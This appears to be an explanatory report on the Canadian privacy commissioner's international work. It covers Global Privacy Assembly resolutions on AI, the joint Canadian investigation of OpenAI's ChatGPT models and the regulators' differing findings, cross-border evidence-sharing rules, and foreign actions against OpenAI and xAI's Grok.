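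On 19 September 2025, at the end of the Seoul conference, the members elected Dufresne chair of the Executive Committee for two years. No Canadian commissioner had held the post before. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on election as Chair* (Dufresne, 2025) lists three themes for the term: the privacy effects of technology, young people's privacy, and data flows that support strong economies and a high level of protection.

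The chair has more influence than power. Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024), the chair represents the Assembly, convenes and leads the Executive Committee, supervises the secretariat and keeps order at the annual sessions. The committee votes when it cannot reach consensus, and the chair breaks ties. The chair has no casting vote on resolutions, which the whole membership decides. Members send draft resolutions to the chair, whose listed functions do not include a veto over them.

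Dufresne also cannot speak for the members on a new issue whenever he likes. The committee can propose a statement between conferences, but it cannot issue it in the Assembly's name if more than 10% of members (at least 14 of 130) abstain or opt out.

Dufresne has used the position to promote the OPC's resolution. In an April speech, *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Venice Privacy Symposium* (Dufresne, 2026), he presented the resolution as part of the Assembly's case for AI that respects human rights and predicted that it would become more relevant with agentic AI.

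### Brussels, November 2026

The 48th assembly met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026 (dates from the Cyprus News Agency's *Συμμετοχή Επιτρόπου Προστασίας Δεδομένων σε Διάσκεψη της Global Privacy Assembly*, 2026). Members adopted a resolution on agentic AI. The G7 authorities had issued only a short paragraph on the subject in June. CNIL's *AI and Education*, a notice of 3 December, gives only the subject of the agentic AI resolution, listing it alongside others on privacy-enhancing technologies, data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and exchanging best practice.

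The Seoul resolution suggests why agents need separate treatment. Suppose a landlord's agent screens 200 rental applications overnight and emails rejections to 170 applicants. An employee who reviews the rejections at nine the next morning cannot meet the condition on timing, because some applicants may already have taken worse flats. The landlord could make the agent hold every rejection for approval, or only the riskiest ones, which the Seoul text would support. Either choice would slow the agent down, and speed is a major reason to use one.

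The resolution on AI in education came from a working group chaired by the CNIL. The group had surveyed members about AI in schools the year before, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *DEWG Annual Report 2025* (2025). The resolution contains 11 principles for companies, schools and public authorities. The first is the best interests of the child, and others cover automated decisions, security and the terms on which schools buy software. For example, a school choosing an AI tutor would assess the privacy risks before pupils use it and specify in the contract what the supplier may do with pupils' answers. The members also called for a legal framework for AI in schools and made six commitments, mainly to raise awareness, write further guidance and cooperate.

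Guernsey's regulator took part as a new member of the Executive Committee. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reported that the regulator led a panel on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI and why international partnership matters to new and smaller authorities.

### Do members apply the resolutions?

The most detailed evidence is the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (July 2025). It predates the Seoul vote, so it can only show what happened to earlier texts, and it records modest progress. The interim report on generative AI, which members had considered for the 2024 assembly, had moved to 2025 and was still to come. The British, Italian and German authorities were leading work on applying the employment resolution, but the group reported no results from it.

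Two other projects, a study of discrimination in insurance and a survey of how well members can audit AI systems, had no leader, and the group postponed both to its next work plan. The British, German and Kenyan authorities had agreed to join the survey. Its delay is the more serious, because a regulator that cannot test a system will find it hard to tell real human oversight from a formality.

The working group has nearly 40 member authorities and met twice in the first half of 2025. It planned to compile a list of the AI guidelines that privacy regulators have issued and to update it twice a year. The list would show whether regulators turn the resolutions into national guidance, but not whether companies follow that guidance.

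The Executive Committee has tried to improve follow-up. Minutes from the Global Privacy Assembly (2024) record that its strategy subcommittee asked to meet the sponsors of the 2023 resolutions to find out how those resolutions would be carried out. Rules adopted later that year gave the subcommittee the regular task of working with main sponsors on timely implementation. The OPC is the main sponsor of the oversight resolution, so Dufresne's office has to produce much of the evidence that the resolution is working.

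A recent Irish case shows a regulator applying principles similar to the Assembly's, but it is weaker evidence that the resolutions themselves made a difference. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies, co-sponsored both of the 2025 AI resolutions. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools could read. It objected partly on behalf of people who write to someone with such an agent without knowing that it may process their messages. That objection is close to what the Assembly agreed on reuse and reasonable expectations. But the Commission relied on the GDPR, did not mention the Assembly, and could have demanded the same commitments without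 the resolutions.

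## The OpenAI investigation and cooperation with foreign regulators

Regulators investigating the same company, unlike those agreeing on a resolution, benefit from sharing evidence such as internal documents, interview notes and test results. The OPC must normally keep this material confidential. The main exception for foreign counterparts is section 23.1 of the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), which Parliament added in 2010. It lets the commissioner share such material with a foreign privacy regulator, or with a foreign body, such as the FTC, that regulates similar conduct under another kind of law.

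The commissioner can share information with a foreign regulator if it is relevant to an actual or potential foreign case about conduct that would also breach PIPEDA, or if the OPC must share it to get something useful in return. For example, if an engineer told the OPC that a developer kept children's posts in its training data, the OPC could send the interview notes to the Irish regulator for a case it was considering about that practice. Interest from Irish officials would not be enough on its own.

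The two offices must also have a written arrangement that limits the information the OPC shares to what is necessary, restricts its use to the original purpose, and forbids the recipient to pass it on without the commissioner's consent. The OPC's *Memorandums of understanding* lists 15 arrangements, including those with Ireland, Germany, Romania, Uruguay and the Dubai International Financial Centre. The OPC also has one with the British regulator. These arrangements allow the offices to share information but don't require them to.

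Two networks help investigators find each other. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network is best known for its "sweeps", in which many authorities simultaneously check websites and apps for the same problem. The GPA's enforcement cooperation group became permanent in 2019, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *International Partnerships* (2022), and coordinates joint statements to industry. Authorities that belong to a network still need a written arrangement.

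### The OpenAI case, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the OPC began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed a person's information without consent. The Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation* dates the announcement to 4 April, five days after Italy's order against the company. In May the OPC closed that complaint and opened a broader case on its own initiative with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, its only formal partners.

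*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), the four offices' full report, states that investigators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online. They also tested ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The offices therefore relied heavily on the company's account of its training data and safeguards.

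OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not cover anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no staff or premises in Canada. The offices replied that the company had built ChatGPT partly from the personal information of people in Canada, and still held and used that data. They cited *Lawson v. Accusearch*, a 2007 ruling involving an American data broker, to support their position that PIPEDA can apply to foreign companies.

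The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in spring 2023. OpenAI retired them in July 2024 and April 2025, before the offices published their report on 6 May 2026, three years after opening the joint case. The offices did not test the newer models.

### What the offices found

The offices accepted that developing a chatbot was an appropriate purpose, but they objected to how OpenAI had gathered its data. More than 99% of the pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns language, came from publicly accessible web pages. OpenAI had removed some types of site, such as pornographic sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details. It had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. The offices concluded that the data necessarily included medical details, political opinions and information about children, and that the collection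 was too broad.

To show that OpenAI could have been less intrusive, the regulators pointed to a filter it developed later, which masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. This argument is weak because a recent tool does not prove that OpenAI could have built one at a comparable cost in 2022. Their better argument was that OpenAI was already excluding other categories of sites and could have excluded children's sites in the same way.

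On consent, OpenAI argued that people who post on the open web without restrictions expect companies to crawl their posts, as search engines do. It cited a 2025 Alberta ruling about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which the court had said that people expect this of search engines. The offices answered that a search engine helps people find a page, whereas ChatGPT generates new text that may be false. They added that someone who wrote a post years before ChatGPT existed could not have expected the post to be used this way.

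The OPC and the Alberta and British Columbia offices therefore found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the scraped data. PIPEDA exempts some "publicly available" information from consent, but its regulations define the term too narrowly to cover social media posts. For these two models, this finding answers the question that the G7 authorities left open in 2023. The three offices also found that OpenAI needed express consent to train on users' chats, even though all four offices had accepted that practice as proportionate.

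The other findings concerned how OpenAI handled personal information after collecting it. The company had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had not assessed the general accuracy of their output about people. A person with a common name who asked for their information might learn only whether the name appeared in the training data. OpenAI could not remove someone's details from a trained model, so it blocked those details from ChatGPT's answers. It had launched the models without a final policy on how long to keep personal information.

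### OpenAI's response

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings and maintained that it mostly complied with the laws. But it negotiated with the offices and described changes it had already made, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). These included the filter, a web search feature that cites sources, and formal retention rules.

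The filter matters most. In OpenAI's tests on a public benchmark of synthetic text, it found 98% to 99% of the personal information after some training on the same benchmark. Even at that rate, it would leave one to two million identifiers unmasked in a web dataset that contained 100 million. The actual rate could be higher or lower, and the offices could not check it because they had no access to OpenAI's systems.

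OpenAI also made new commitments. It would publish a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices when the report came out. Within three months, it would warn people using ChatGPT without signing in, before their first prompt, that it might review their chats and use them to train its models. Within six months, by 6 November 2026, it would test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' underage relatives and make data exports easier to read. OpenAI must send the four offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met every commitment.

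### Why the four offices reached different conclusions

The offices shared their evidence and made joint recommendations, but each applied its own statute:

- The OPC found the complaint well-founded and conditionally resolved. It considered that OpenAI's measures would significantly reduce the remaining risk to individuals.
- Alberta and British Columbia found it well-founded and unresolved. Their laws are more specific about consent, and they concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for scraped data and could not obtain it. The new measures did not change that.
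- Quebec considered the issues of appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, and consent and retention unresolved. It made no finding on openness or accuracy because its law differs too much on those points.

The law professor Teresa Scassa wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that the joint approach to investigation started to falter in this case. The disagreement matters in practice because the provincial offices can issue orders and the OPC cannot. Quebec's regulator expressly kept the option of investigating further or issuing orders.

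The OPC's more lenient conclusion is open to question. It relied partly on the filter and partly on a change in public expectations, since people now know more about generative AI and so are more likely to expect developers to train on public pages. But a current model may still learn from a post written in 2012, and the offices had themselves said that its writer could not have foreseen this. The filter helps by separating the post from the writer's name. Changed expectations are a much weaker justification for training on old posts, and relying on them also rewards developers for making a disputed practice familiar.

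### The findings and the 2023 G7 statement

The findings overlap substantially with the eight areas of concern that the G7 authorities had named in June 2023.

| G7 area | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | No valid consent for training on scraped data or users' chats (OPC, Alberta, British Columbia) |
| Security | Not one of the seven issues investigated |
| Accuracy and fairness | Accuracy rules breached (OPC, Alberta, British Columbia); fairness not a separate issue |
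| Transparency | Sources of training data not clear enough (OPC, Alberta, British Columbia) |
| Technical documentation | Not a separate issue, though Quebec found too little documentation of notice and consent |
| Individual rights | Inadequate access, correction and deletion |
| Accountability along the supply chain | OpenAI failed its own accountability duties; its business customers' uses were out of scope |
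| Limits on collection | Web collection too broad; use of chats proportionate |

The overlap does not show that the statement influenced the investigation. The OPC had opened its case before the G7 authorities met, and both texts draw on the same long-standing privacy principles. The investigation added facts specific to OpenAI.

### Contact with foreign regulators

The public record shows very little contact between the OPC and foreign regulators about OpenAI. The offices list OpenAI's submissions, interviews with its employees, their own tests and public material as their main sources. The list names no foreign regulator. Neither the OPC's overview nor its news release, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), mentions any exchange with one. Dufresne (2026) named only the three provinces when he thanked his partners in *Statement by the Privacy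 Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*.

The joint report draws on published international work. The offices cited a preliminary assessment of ChatGPT from May 2024 and an opinion on AI models from December 2024, both by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. OpenAI responded that authorities had reached a range of outcomes. The offices also cited the OPC's report on a 2024 international sweep of deceptive website design as evidence that privacy settings can confuse people.

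The OPC may well have been in private contact with other regulators about OpenAI. Dufresne met his Italian and Japanese counterparts in Tokyo in June 2023, soon after all three offices had acted on OpenAI, and any evidence they shared would have been confidential. But the OPC did not sign its cooperation agreements with the French and Japanese authorities until December 2025, when the investigation was nearly over.

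The 23andMe case shows what a formal cross-border investigation involves. The OPC and the British Information Commissioner's Office announced it together in June 2024, after an attacker used passwords stolen from other sites to get into customers' accounts at the genetic testing company. They shared the work under the OPC's *Memorandum of Understanding (United Kingdom)* and published their findings together a year later. Each office applied its own law, which is why only the British office imposed a fine. A breach with a known date and a known group of victims is much easier to investigate jointly than the training of a language model.

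### Foreign actions against OpenAI

Other regulators acted faster than the OPC, but their actions were mostly narrower or did not last.

| Authority | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Temporary ban, March 2023; €15 million fine, November 2024 | OpenAI changed its practices in 2023; court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Japan | Warning, June 2023 | No fine; the regulator asked for care with sensitive data and a notice in Japanese |
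| South Korea | Fine of 3.6 million won (under US$3,000), July 2023 | Penalty for not reporting a data breach in time, with recommendations on wider compliance |
| European Data Protection Board | Task force, April 2023; preliminary assessment, May 2024 | Common views for national authorities, but no penalty |
| Ireland | Lead EU authority for OpenAI from February 2024 | Received other EU authorities' files |

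The Italian case went furthest, with the Garante fining OpenAI over its legal basis for training, its privacy notices, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report a breach or run an information campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision.

The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier breaches. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's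 *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. A notice on the page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) says the decision was "temporarily removed" because of the judgment and mentions no further appeal. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to examine the substance of the case, but PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that critics have long faulted that regulator for slow enforcement against large technology companies.

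The OPC compares better with the other regulators than its weak powers would suggest. Its recommendations are not binding, yet they produced commitments with deadlines, while the largest fine in the table no longer stands. However, the Garante's emergency order of 2023 led OpenAI to make changes within weeks, while the OPC needed three years. If the Irish regulator does investigate, the OPC already has the written arrangement it would need to share evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

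### Scraping, AI-generated imagery and Grok

The OPC has also worked with foreign authorities on problems that involve many companies. In August 2023, it and 11 other members of the GPA's enforcement group published a statement on data scraping. They told the owners of large social media platforms that personal information on public pages remains subject to privacy law and that the platforms must protect it from scrapers. After discussions with the companies, a larger group issued a follow-up in October 2024, adding that platforms must also comply with privacy law when they train AI on their own users' data. Both statements deal mainly with the sites that hold the data, rather than with developers, such as OpenAI, that copy it.

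The same group coordinated the 23 February 2026 joint statement on AI-generated imagery. In it, dozens of authorities responded to tools that make realistic sexual or otherwise harmful images of real people without their consent. They asked companies for safeguards against misuse, clear information about what a system can do, a quick way to have images removed, and stronger protection for children. The statement creates no new duties, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on the OpenAI case recommends it to organisations that use AI.

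The controversy over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had made the subject urgent. In February 2025, the OPC had opened an investigation of the social network X over the use of Canadians' personal information to train AI. In January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to create sexualised images of others, the OPC extended that investigation and opened one into xAI, to examine whether the companies had valid consent to use people's information to create such images.

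The British regulator announced investigations of X and xAI on 3 February 2026. Two weeks later, the Irish regulator, which had been examining Grok's training data since April 2025, opened a second inquiry into X over the images. The three offices were then examining Grok at the same time, as several regulators had done with ChatGPT in 2023. The OPC has written arrangements with the British and Irish offices, so it can exchange evidence on Grok with them if they choose to cooperate.
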